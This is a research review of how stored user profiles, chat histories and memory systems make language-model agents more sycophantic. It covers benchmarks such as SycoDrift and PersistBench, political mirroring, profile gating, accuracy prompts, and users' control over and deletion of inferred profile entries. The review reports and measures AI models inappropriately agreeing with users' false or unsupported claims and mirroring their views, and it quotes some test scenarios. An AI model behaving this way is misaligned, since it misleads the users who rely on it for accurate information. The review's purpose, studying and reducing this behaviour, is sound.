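An agent's notes about its user can make it more likely to agree with them, even when they don't ask for agreement. Suppose Maria's stored profile describes her as an experienced editor who reads people well. She tells the agent, "The client hasn't replied in three days, so he's accepted the new deadline. Send him the schedule." Three days of silence is weak evidence that he accepted. The profile might lead the agent to defer to her experience when it might otherwise have pointed this out before sending the schedule.

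### Agreement that the facts support

An agent should agree with users when they are right, as when Maria says the client is away this week and his automatic reply confirms it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta therefore study inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses what users say about the world, their wishes or themselves when it should correct or qualify those statements.

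Their grader, a language model, first gives the user's claim a label such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and fixed rules combine the two judgements. Endorsing a valid claim is correct, and strongly challenging one is a separate error called inappropriate pushback. A reply can also fail without stating agreement. If the agent sent Maria's schedule without comment, it would be treating an unsupported claim as true.

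Counting all agreement as sycophancy can exaggerate the problem. The researchers applied their grader to three datasets of human comparisons between language-model replies. In two of them, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. For inappropriate agreement, the margins were only 2.3 and 2.0 points. Some of the drop is because the measure of inappropriate agreement is coarser, but much of the agreement that people preferred was warranted. In the third dataset, both margins were close to zero.

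A model can also reflect a user's outlook without agreeing with any particular claim. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation or flattery, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. For example, a model might describe a news story from a conservative user's standpoint without endorsing conservatism. Some mirroring is useful, as when an agent arranges a schedule by magazine issue because Maria plans that way. Jain and colleagues accept that people's values partly determine when mirroring becomes excessive.

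### A profile just before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test called SycoDrift from 3,298 messages written in the voices of 953 invented people. For each message, Claude 4.5 Opus chose a detail about the person that would make disagreeing feel harder and wrote a claim around it. In one message, a high-school student has built a college essay around a statistic linking gender-inclusive housing to fewer mental health crises. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether they are on the right track. No good evidence supports the statistic, so the model should challenge it firmly.

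Fourteen models answered the same messages under 13 conditions, which differed in the text before the message. The table shows how seven of these conditions changed the rate of inappropriate agreement compared with the message alone. When a condition includes both a profile and a conversation, the profile comes first. Each conversation is about 32,000 tokens long.

| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
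|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 |
| Mathematics, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| The user's own past conversations | +1.70 |
| A very different person's conversations | +2.2 |
| The user's own profile, then technical questions | +2.42 |
| The user's own profile, then their own conversations | +3.53 |

The profile alone raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement from about 22% to about 29%. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, which almost never agreed inappropriately to begin with, to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. But a high initial rate didn't always mean a large increase, since Gemini 2.5 Pro started at about 48% and rose by only 2.4 points.

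The different person's profile puts the same kind of text in the same place, and its small effect was not statistically significant. This rules out the possibility that any description of a person makes models more agreeable, but it doesn't show that the description has to be true. The researchers chose the other person to differ as much as possible from the user in age, gender, occupation, politics and race, so the profile was irrelevant to the message as well as wrong about the user. A false but relevant profile, such as one that described the student as a housing researcher, might increase agreement as much as a true one.

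Length doesn't explain the increase, at least at 32,000 tokens, because the technical questions slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Some of the increase doesn't require any knowledge of the user, because the other person's conversations raised the rate slightly more than the user's own did. A conversation with only about 10% personal material raised it by 2.4 points. Personal talk of any kind may lead a model to respond more supportively.

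Adding the profile raised agreement less when other text separated it from the message. The increase was 6.97 points when the profile came right before the message, 3.87 when technical questions came between them, and 1.82 when the user's own conversations did. Repeated information can't explain the drop to 3.87, because the technical questions contain no information about the user. It may explain the further drop to 1.82, because the user's conversations already contain much of the profile's information. But the increase also fell below 3.87, to 2.8 points, when the conversations belonged to someone else, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

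The figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. Claude wrote each message to exploit its user's traits, and real users rarely fit their profiles so neatly. The grader also flags too many replies as inappropriate agreement. It matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 replies, and all 24 disagreements were replies that it flagged and the majority did not. This affects the absolute rates more than the differences between conditions, since the grader wasn't shown which condition a reply came from.

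### Two weeks of real use

Jain and colleagues used real people's chat histories instead of invented users. For two weeks, 38 US college students took their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending 90 on average. Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it neither said nor suggested that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of human annotators about 81.5% of the time.

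The table shows the share of replies that were sycophantic when the model had no context, then the change in percentage points when it had a student's full conversation history or a memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
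| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The three increases from memory profiles are more similar as shares of the possible increase than in percentage points. GPT 4.1 Mini was already sycophantic in 73% of replies, so its rate could rise by at most 27 points. The profile produced roughly 64% of the possible increase for Gemini, 52% for Claude and 59% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

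The profile had much more effect on these three models than the conversations did, which is surprising because it only summarises those conversations. However, only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Giving the models the same instruction with an empty profile, or with another student's, could test this.

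Unrelated factual and writing conversations raised agreement for some models, even though they contained no information about the student. The increase was 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The technical questions in SycoDrift lowered agreement on average, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of text or the choice of models.

The study paired each student's profile, built from their real history, with the same ten scenarios, which described conflicts that were not the students' own. One scenario asked, "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" A profile built from questions about coursework and recipes is little evidence about who was right in such a conflict, so it can't justify the change in the verdict.

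### When the model has understood the user's politics

Jain and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student saw two explanations per topic, one written with their conversation history and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own political views. In a separate prompt, the models guessed the student's politics from the same history. The student rated that guess from +2 (very accurate) to −2 (very inaccurate). If the model declined to guess, the score was 0.

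Leaving out the terms for gender and political leaning, the analysis estimates:

change in similarity = β₁ + β₂ × accuracy of the guess

β₁ is the effect of having the history when the model can't tell what the student's politics are. It was 0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. β₂ was 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and both were significant. When the guess was very accurate, the explanations therefore moved towards the student's views by an extra 0.40 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

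A more accurate user model can therefore make mirroring worse. Better accuracy would have helped with the stereotyped guess that Maria was a mother, but here the slant was greatest when the guesses about the user were accurate. Developers can't assume a system that understands its users better will give them a more balanced picture of politics.

The students rated both explanations without being told which one used their history, so a generous rater would have scored both higher. But the researchers didn't control how well a model understood each student. Students whose politics were easy to guess had probably talked more about politics, and that material itself may have shaped the explanations. A stronger test would add a correct statement of the student's politics to some histories and a false one to others.

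For personal advice, however, how accurately a model described a student's personality had no significant relation to how often it sided with the student. Agreement and mirroring may therefore need different remedies.

### Memories that keep the claim and lose the correction

How a system stores a user's views also affects agreement. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user states a misconception and an assistant responds. They asked a model a multiple-choice question on the subject, giving it either the full conversation or the snippets that a commercial memory system had extracted. They counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to the one that matched the user's misconception.

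On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the full conversation. The rate was 41.2% with the memory system Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. On science questions, the rate stayed below 4% in every case.

The main cause seems to be that the systems store what the user said and drop what the assistant answered. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user took the claim back. Replacing the snippets with a summary of similar length that covered both sides of the conversation lowered the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%.

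*OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests in which the user refers to something that isn't in the agent's memory, to see whether the agent goes along with it. For example, Maria might say, "He agreed to this last month, remember?" when the agent has no record of such an agreement.

Mem0 also corrected about 87% of the model's initial wrong answers to moral questions when the user's stored belief was correct, although there were few such answers. The same process can therefore help or harm accuracy, depending on whether the user is right.

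### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's false factual claim, comes from a general process of updating on context rather than from a tendency to please users. They argue that models revise their answers in response to any claim in their context, and give unsupported claims from users too much weight.

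Under Bayes' rule, an agent should give a claim more weight when the speaker is more reliable. Suppose the agent knows that a call is at either five or six and is 90% sure it is at five, so the odds are 9 to 1. Maria then says it is at six. If she is right about call times 60% of the time, her statement is 1.5 times as likely if the call is at six as if it is at five. Dividing 9 by 1.5 leaves odds of 6 to 1, so the agent should still think five is more likely. If she is right 95% of the time, her statement is 19 times as likely if the call is at six, and the agent should now think six is more likely.

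Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models factual questions that the models normally answered correctly, along with a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user made it. They also followed it more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a trusted source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

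Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference to how much they agreed with the user. This counts against the idea that they agree to win approval in that conversation. But training that rewarded agreement could have led them to agree even when the user won't see the answer, so the result doesn't settle how the behaviour arose.

If sycophancy and useful updating share a mechanism, reducing one may reduce the other. Averaged over questions where the suggestion was right and where it was wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the good advice.

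The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models. In each, they set 1,000 of the model's billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported giving in to users. The models gave in less and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

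### What updating leaves unexplained

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that a user's claimed expertise had almost no effect on how often seven open models agreed with a wrong answer. A model that weighs evidence sensibly should give more weight to an expert's view than to a beginner's. When a user simply stated a wrong answer, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed this by no more than 4.4 points for any model. The models' internal representations of users with different levels of expertise also largely overlapped.

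These were small models, and three of them had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas Shapira and colleagues tested current models. The weaker models may have updated on the claim without being able to judge its source, giving a stranger's guess as much weight as a specialist's opinion.

Both studies also found that a claim had more influence when it came from the user than from an unspecified third party. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured this extra effect on models' estimates of, for example, how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. The prompt included no opinion, a named third person's opinion or the user's opinion. The table shows how far the model's estimate moved towards the opinion, in log-odds.

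| Model | A third person holds the opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

The extra effect nearly doubled the odds for Llama but raised them by about 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. So updating on a claim regardless of who makes it doesn't fully explain the change in agreement, but the unexplained part is small in the two strongest models.

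The account explains less about profiles. A profile can be relevant evidence if it shows that the user knows the subject, but SycoDrift's messages often extend a user's expertise to an unrelated field. Profiles also increased inappropriate agreement on questions that depend only partly on factual knowledge. The increase was 5.2 points for factual claims, 6.0 for users' beliefs about themselves and 11.6 for claims about the nature of AI. The advice Jain and colleagues studied concerned blame, not facts. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that excessive validation of a user's feelings or moral views shares the mechanism they identified.

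A profile may also cause an agent to count the same opinion twice. If Maria's profile says she thinks clients accept whatever they don't object to, her message about the deadline only repeats that opinion.

### What a scaffold inherits

These studies gave models a profile, a history or a claim, and then a question, without asking them to reason about the user before answering. Jain and colleagues did have two models guess students' politics, but in a separate prompt, and the guesses weren't used to generate the explanations. The results therefore apply to the part of a scaffold that loads stored information about the user. They don't show whether having a model write a hypothesis about the user's mental state makes inappropriate agreement more or less likely.

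Writing down a hypothesis about what the user believes could make an agent more or less sycophantic. The hypothesis might act like another profile, and it would appear exactly where SycoDrift's profiles had the most effect. Stated assumptions about reassurance left replies at least as sycophantic as before, which supports this worry. But writing "Maria believes the client has accepted" could help the agent treat her belief as something to check, much as PICTURE keeps a character's belief separate from the truth.

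A direct test would give an agent the same requests in four versions: without a profile, with a profile, with a profile and an instruction to state what the user believes, and with a profile and control text of the same length as that instruction. Half of the users' claims should be true, so that an agent can't get the best score by disagreeing with everyone. *Pander Score* (2026) offers a suitable measure of how much a model's expressed confidence in the same claim changes with the stance in the user's message. A score near zero is desirable only when the user's stance provides no evidence about the claim.

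Until someone runs such a test, developers face conflicting advice. The agent should restate the relevant part of the user model just before acting so that it affects the action, but a profile in that position also increases agreement the most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems may need to gate profiles or omit them when a task calls for correction. The content of the restatement probably matters too. "Maria is an experienced editor who reads people well" gives the agent a reason to defer to her. "Maria believes the client has accepted, but he has not replied" includes a fact that casts doubt on her belief, which gives the agent a reason to ask the client before sending the schedule.

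## Letting users correct the model and limiting when it is used

A user-modelling scaffold needs a way for users to find and correct false entries, and a way to keep true entries out of decisions they have no bearing on. For example, the agent's note that Maria is a mother is false, and she would delete it if she knew about it. Her profile also correctly describes her as an experienced editor who reads people well. She has no reason to delete that, but the agent shouldn't use it to decide whether a client has accepted a deadline.

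### What the user can see and change

Users can correct an inference more easily when it is a single sentence with its evidence attached. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that watches a person's screen and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends separating what the user stated from what the system concluded, and linking replies to the memories they are based on.

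An entry for Maria might read "Keeps her evenings free for her children. Inferred from four newsletter subscriptions. Confidence 0.6." She could then do one of three things.

- Affirming the entry marks it as confirmed, so the agent can rely on it without asking again.
- Editing it replaces the guess with her own statement, such as "Takes client calls until 7 p.m."
- Deleting it removes the entry and should also remove anything the agent concluded from it, such as a rule to decline evening calls.

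Deletion is the hardest to get right. A tiered memory like ToM-SWE's keeps the old sessions, so the agent could draw the same conclusion from the same newsletters again. To prevent this, the agent has to store Maria's rejection of the inference, which also keeps a record of what she wanted deleted. A more general rule, such as "Do not infer family status", avoids keeping that record.

Users also need to know what an entry stands for, because "values family life" could reflect only four newsletters. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) warns of a similar problem in its system, which turns vague qualities into computable functions. A function named after creativity may only count something. The system therefore describes what each function measures, and the user has to accept it, reject it or ask for changes before the next question.

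A user's approval isn't independent proof that an entry is right. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the meeting transcripts and chats of 20 people at one organisation and rated their communication style on a standard questionnaire. The participants rated themselves first, then saw the model's ratings with excerpts as evidence. The excerpts helped them spot mistakes, but also led them to revise their own ratings, either because they noticed something true about themselves or because the profile persuaded them. The model also tended to overrate socially desirable traits, and people may be slow to dispute such ratings.

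### Affirming or removing an inferred preference

Someone's choice of one film over another doesn't by itself show why they chose it, because films differ in so many ways. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each film in many pairs, then condense those reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth. They did the same for moral dilemmas, where one dimension was privacy.

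In two experiments, 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices under one of three conditions. The first group only made choices. The second group also saw three inferences about their preferences after each choice, and affirmed or removed each one. The third group could adjust each inference on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

The preference model gives each dimension a weight. The weights θ are the ones that minimise:

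−Σ log P(choiceₜ | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term favours weights that predict the person's choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the average of the person's feedback on each dimension, with a strength set by μ. A removed inference counts as zero, so removing "likes emotional films" moves the model towards treating the person as indifferent to them. People can report the opposite preference only with the five-level scale.

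The table compares the model with and without this feedback. Accuracy is the percentage-point change on choices the model had not seen. Endorsement is how much participants preferred the profile that used their feedback, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour that profile.

| Feedback | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Endorsement, dilemmas | Endorsement, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
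| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Affirming and removing inferences about films did not improve accuracy, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting profile and rated its predictions as more accurate, possibly because the profile repeated what they had just said. A developer who relies on users' satisfaction with their profiles could therefore miss that the corrections aren't helping. However, the ratings and the accuracy figures don't describe exactly the same model, because participants judged profiles generated during the session, while the accuracy figures use settings the researchers tuned afterwards.

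Choosing sensible dimensions mattered more than correcting them. In the group that gave no feedback, the ten named dimensions beat ten random ones by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

Feedback helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, and less as choices accumulated. If the same holds for assistants, an agent should ask new users to confirm its guesses and rely more on their behaviour once it has months of data on them.

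### A dashboard for unwritten assumptions

Correcting a written profile doesn't necessarily change the implicit user model. If Maria deletes the entry about her children, the newsletters are still in her inbox, and the model may make the same assumption without writing it down. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that displays such assumptions for LLaMa2Chat-13B, now a very old model. Linear probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status during the conversation, and the dashboard showed the top guess for each with a confidence percentage. Users could set a guess to 100% or 0%, which changed the model's activations and produced a new answer.

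The assumptions could change the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. When the researchers asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set socio-economic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

They then had 19 people, mostly students and researchers, use the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, although the sample is too small to establish a difference. Participants valued being able to see and correct the guesses, but seeing them made five uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. One woman got better answers after pinning her gender to male, and said this made her sad.

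Two later displays also use a model's activations, but they show the chatbot's own behaviour instead of its assumptions about the user. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) shows how a chatbot's personality drifts during a conversation. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed a chatbot with or without such a display. Those who saw it did not try meaningfully more prompts than the others (an average of 1.64 different prompts compared with 1.58), so showing users information doesn't ensure that they will act on it.

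### Deciding whether to load the profile

Profile gating means deciding, for each request, whether the agent sees the user's profile, which entries it sees, and where they appear in the prompt. For the first decision, *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether a good reply requires something the user shared earlier, or whether the message and general knowledge are enough.

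Wang and colleagues, who also tested inverted preferences, gave 13 models a user's profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The profile was always loaded in the conditions that included it, while a router decided whether to retrieve memories. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell most with the profile. This result is a reason not to load a profile by default, although it doesn't isolate the router's effect because the profile and the memories contained different information.

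Choosing entries by their similarity to the request can select irrelevant ones. In *OP-Bench*, memory systems retrieved entries even for unrelated questions. Some questions resembled a user's interests without being about them. For these questions, the entries one system retrieved had an average similarity of around 80%, although the right answer used none of them.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of stricter filtering. Its 500 cases test whether a model brings up irrelevant memories, agrees with a stored belief when it shouldn't, or fails to use a memory that would help. Across 18 models, the median failure rates were 53% for irrelevant memories and 97% for wrongly agreeing with stored beliefs. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any of three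 replies went wrong.

Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 60% reduced the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter had removed nearly everything. Having a language model choose the memories lowered irrelevant use from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed. A stored opinion about the subject of a question is relevant to that question, so a relevance filter will probably keep it.

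An agent can also decide how much influence an entry should have. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) lets models ignore a stored preference, use it to support the answer, or let it dominate. Maria's preference for short emails should support most drafts. Her hours of availability should dominate when the agent schedules a call, and the agent should ignore both entries when it does arithmetic.

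Leaving out a profile entry is safer than moving it further from the question, because SycoDrift's profiles still increased unwarranted agreement when other text came in between.

### A short email and a wrong due date

Suppose Maria asks, "Is the Hartley invoice overdue? If it is, draft a reminder." She sent the invoice 20 days ago. The contract allows 14 days for payment, but Maria thinks all her clients have 30. Her profile contains this belief and a preference for emails under 80 words. The agent should follow the preference when it drafts the email, but it shouldn't rely on the belief to decide whether the invoice is overdue.

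A single prompt can separate the two under labelled headings, one for how Maria likes things written and another for what she believes, with an instruction not to treat her beliefs as evidence. The most effective prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues found for balancing these failures included a similar rule against treating users' beliefs and preferences as facts. But that prompt also told the model to sort memories by relevance, and an automated method had optimised the prompt using cases from the same benchmark, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

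Separate calls enforce the division more firmly.

1. The first call receives the question, the invoice and the contract, but not the profile. It finds that the invoice is six days overdue.
2. The second receives this finding and the preference for short emails, and drafts the reminder.
3. The third compares the finding with Maria's belief and adds a note for her: "The contract gives Hartley 14 days, not 30."

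The belief is still useful, because the agent can use it to tell what will surprise Maria. But the gate may leave the first call without a fact it needs, for instance if "Hartley" is Maria's nickname for the client and only the profile explains it. The gate has to let such facts through.

A developer could test the separation by changing the stored belief from 30 days to 60, or the preferred length from 80 words to 200. The second change should lengthen the email, but neither should alter the finding.

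*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) applies a similar division to fact-checking. The verdict and evidence stay fixed while a model rewrites the explanation for a particular reader, and an audit removes versions that depart from the evidence. But simulated readers chose the styles, so the results don't show what real readers prefer.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use a user's history to answer personal questions without it distorting their answers to factual ones. The benchmark has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half require the user's history, and the other half should have the same answer for everyone. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations whether the history was distorting an answer. A hard gate then removed the history's effect on the activations whenever the estimate passed a threshold,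 while a soft version only adjusted the activations. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B with a profile-based method.

| Version | Personal questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Soft adjustment | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Hard gate | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Soft at low risk, hard at high risk | 46.4% | 75.2% |

The combined version recovered most of the factual accuracy with almost no loss on personal questions. But the classifier was trained on factual questions where the history had hurt accuracy and personal questions where it had helped, so it may only distinguish factual questions from personal ones. Maria's request is both, so if a gate removed her whole profile, the answer would have the right due date but not her preferred length.

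### Accurate but cold

Telling the agent to put accuracy first is simpler than any of this. *FIGS* tested such an instruction on eight assistants, in conversations with no stored profile where a simulated user sent five messages. It scored 390 scenarios for sycophancy and another 110 for validation, meaning whether the assistant recognised what the user had shared without distorting it or taking over their decisions. For example, if a team lead is frustrated and suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, the assistant should acknowledge the frustration and still point out that a missed deadline doesn't show intent.

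With an ordinary prompt, the assistants' failure rates on sycophancy ranged from 26.2% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Seven of the eight failed on validation at most 5.5% of the time, while Grok failed 26.4% of the time. The researchers had favoured scenarios in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, so ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer failures.

The factual prompt reduced sycophancy for all eight assistants, by 24 to 57 percentage points, but validation failures rose for all eight, significantly for five. The researchers then wrote a prompt to reduce both problems and tested it on four assistants. The table shows failure rates for two of the four.

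| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash, validation | GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Factual | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Aimed at both | 24.9% | under 2% | 8.2% | under 2% |

A blanket instruction replaces one error with the other because it treats all support in a reply alike. Acknowledging frustration makes no claim about the colleague, so an instruction to prioritise accuracy gives the model no reason to do it, and a model that avoids flattery may leave it out. A three-sentence accuracy prompt also increased validation failures for three of four assistants, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still increased them for two, so the particular wording isn't the whole explanation.

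The prompt aimed at both problems gives separate guidance on judging evidence and on recognising what the user has disclosed. The researchers tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. It also left more sycophancy than the factual prompt did.

### How long to keep a guess

An entry can be accurate when the agent writes it but misleading a month later. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions complained about being reminded of a passing mood and of a cold from weeks earlier. One said that if the AI had to remember the mood at all, "one week is enough." Another objected that an AI treated them as introverted in every situation.

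These complaints suggest different expiry rules for different kinds of entry. A goal such as clearing the inbox before Monday should expire when the task ends, and a mood should expire within days. A preference can last until the user contradicts it, but the agent should record where it applies. Nobody appears to have compared expiry periods experimentally. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark that covers changing preferences and restraint with private information, could be a starting point for such a comparison.

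### What users want an agent to forget

A written hypothesis about what someone fears or wants can be more private than their name. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories that users had donated. ChatGPT saved 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. About 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. Some included health information, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive details unless the user asks. These shares are approximate, because a language model assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time. Most of the memories (84%) came directly from what users had said, but some users still didn't welcome them.

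In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents in which people wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. They sorted these into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences, which the usual lists of sensitive data leave out. Existing controls let users switch memory off, delete entries one by one, or open a temporary chat before they start talking. None of these helps someone who shares a secret midway through a conversation and doesn't want to find and delete it later.

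The FENCE system has users choose categories of information once. It then detects conversations that contain such information and keeps them out of memory, though the assistant can still use the information in its current answer. In a 15-person study, participants found this more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. But FENCE excludes the whole conversation by default, so if Maria mentioned a health problem while explaining how she likes her emails, neither would be saved unless she overrode the rule.

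Any automatic filter will also let some things through. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) finds current methods for choosing which sessions to store too inaccurate to deliver the full benefit, and its own approach can't correct an entry after storing it. Users in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to approve updates before the system saved them and to turn on parts of the memory for particular tasks. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should stop developers from hiding such controls deep in a settings menu.

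An agent can store less about its users by asking them questions instead of inferring the answers. If it asks Maria whether she can take a call at six, it can use her answer to reply to the client and then discard the answer. An inference about her evenings would have to stay in her profile to be useful next time, and she would have to find it there before she could correct it.
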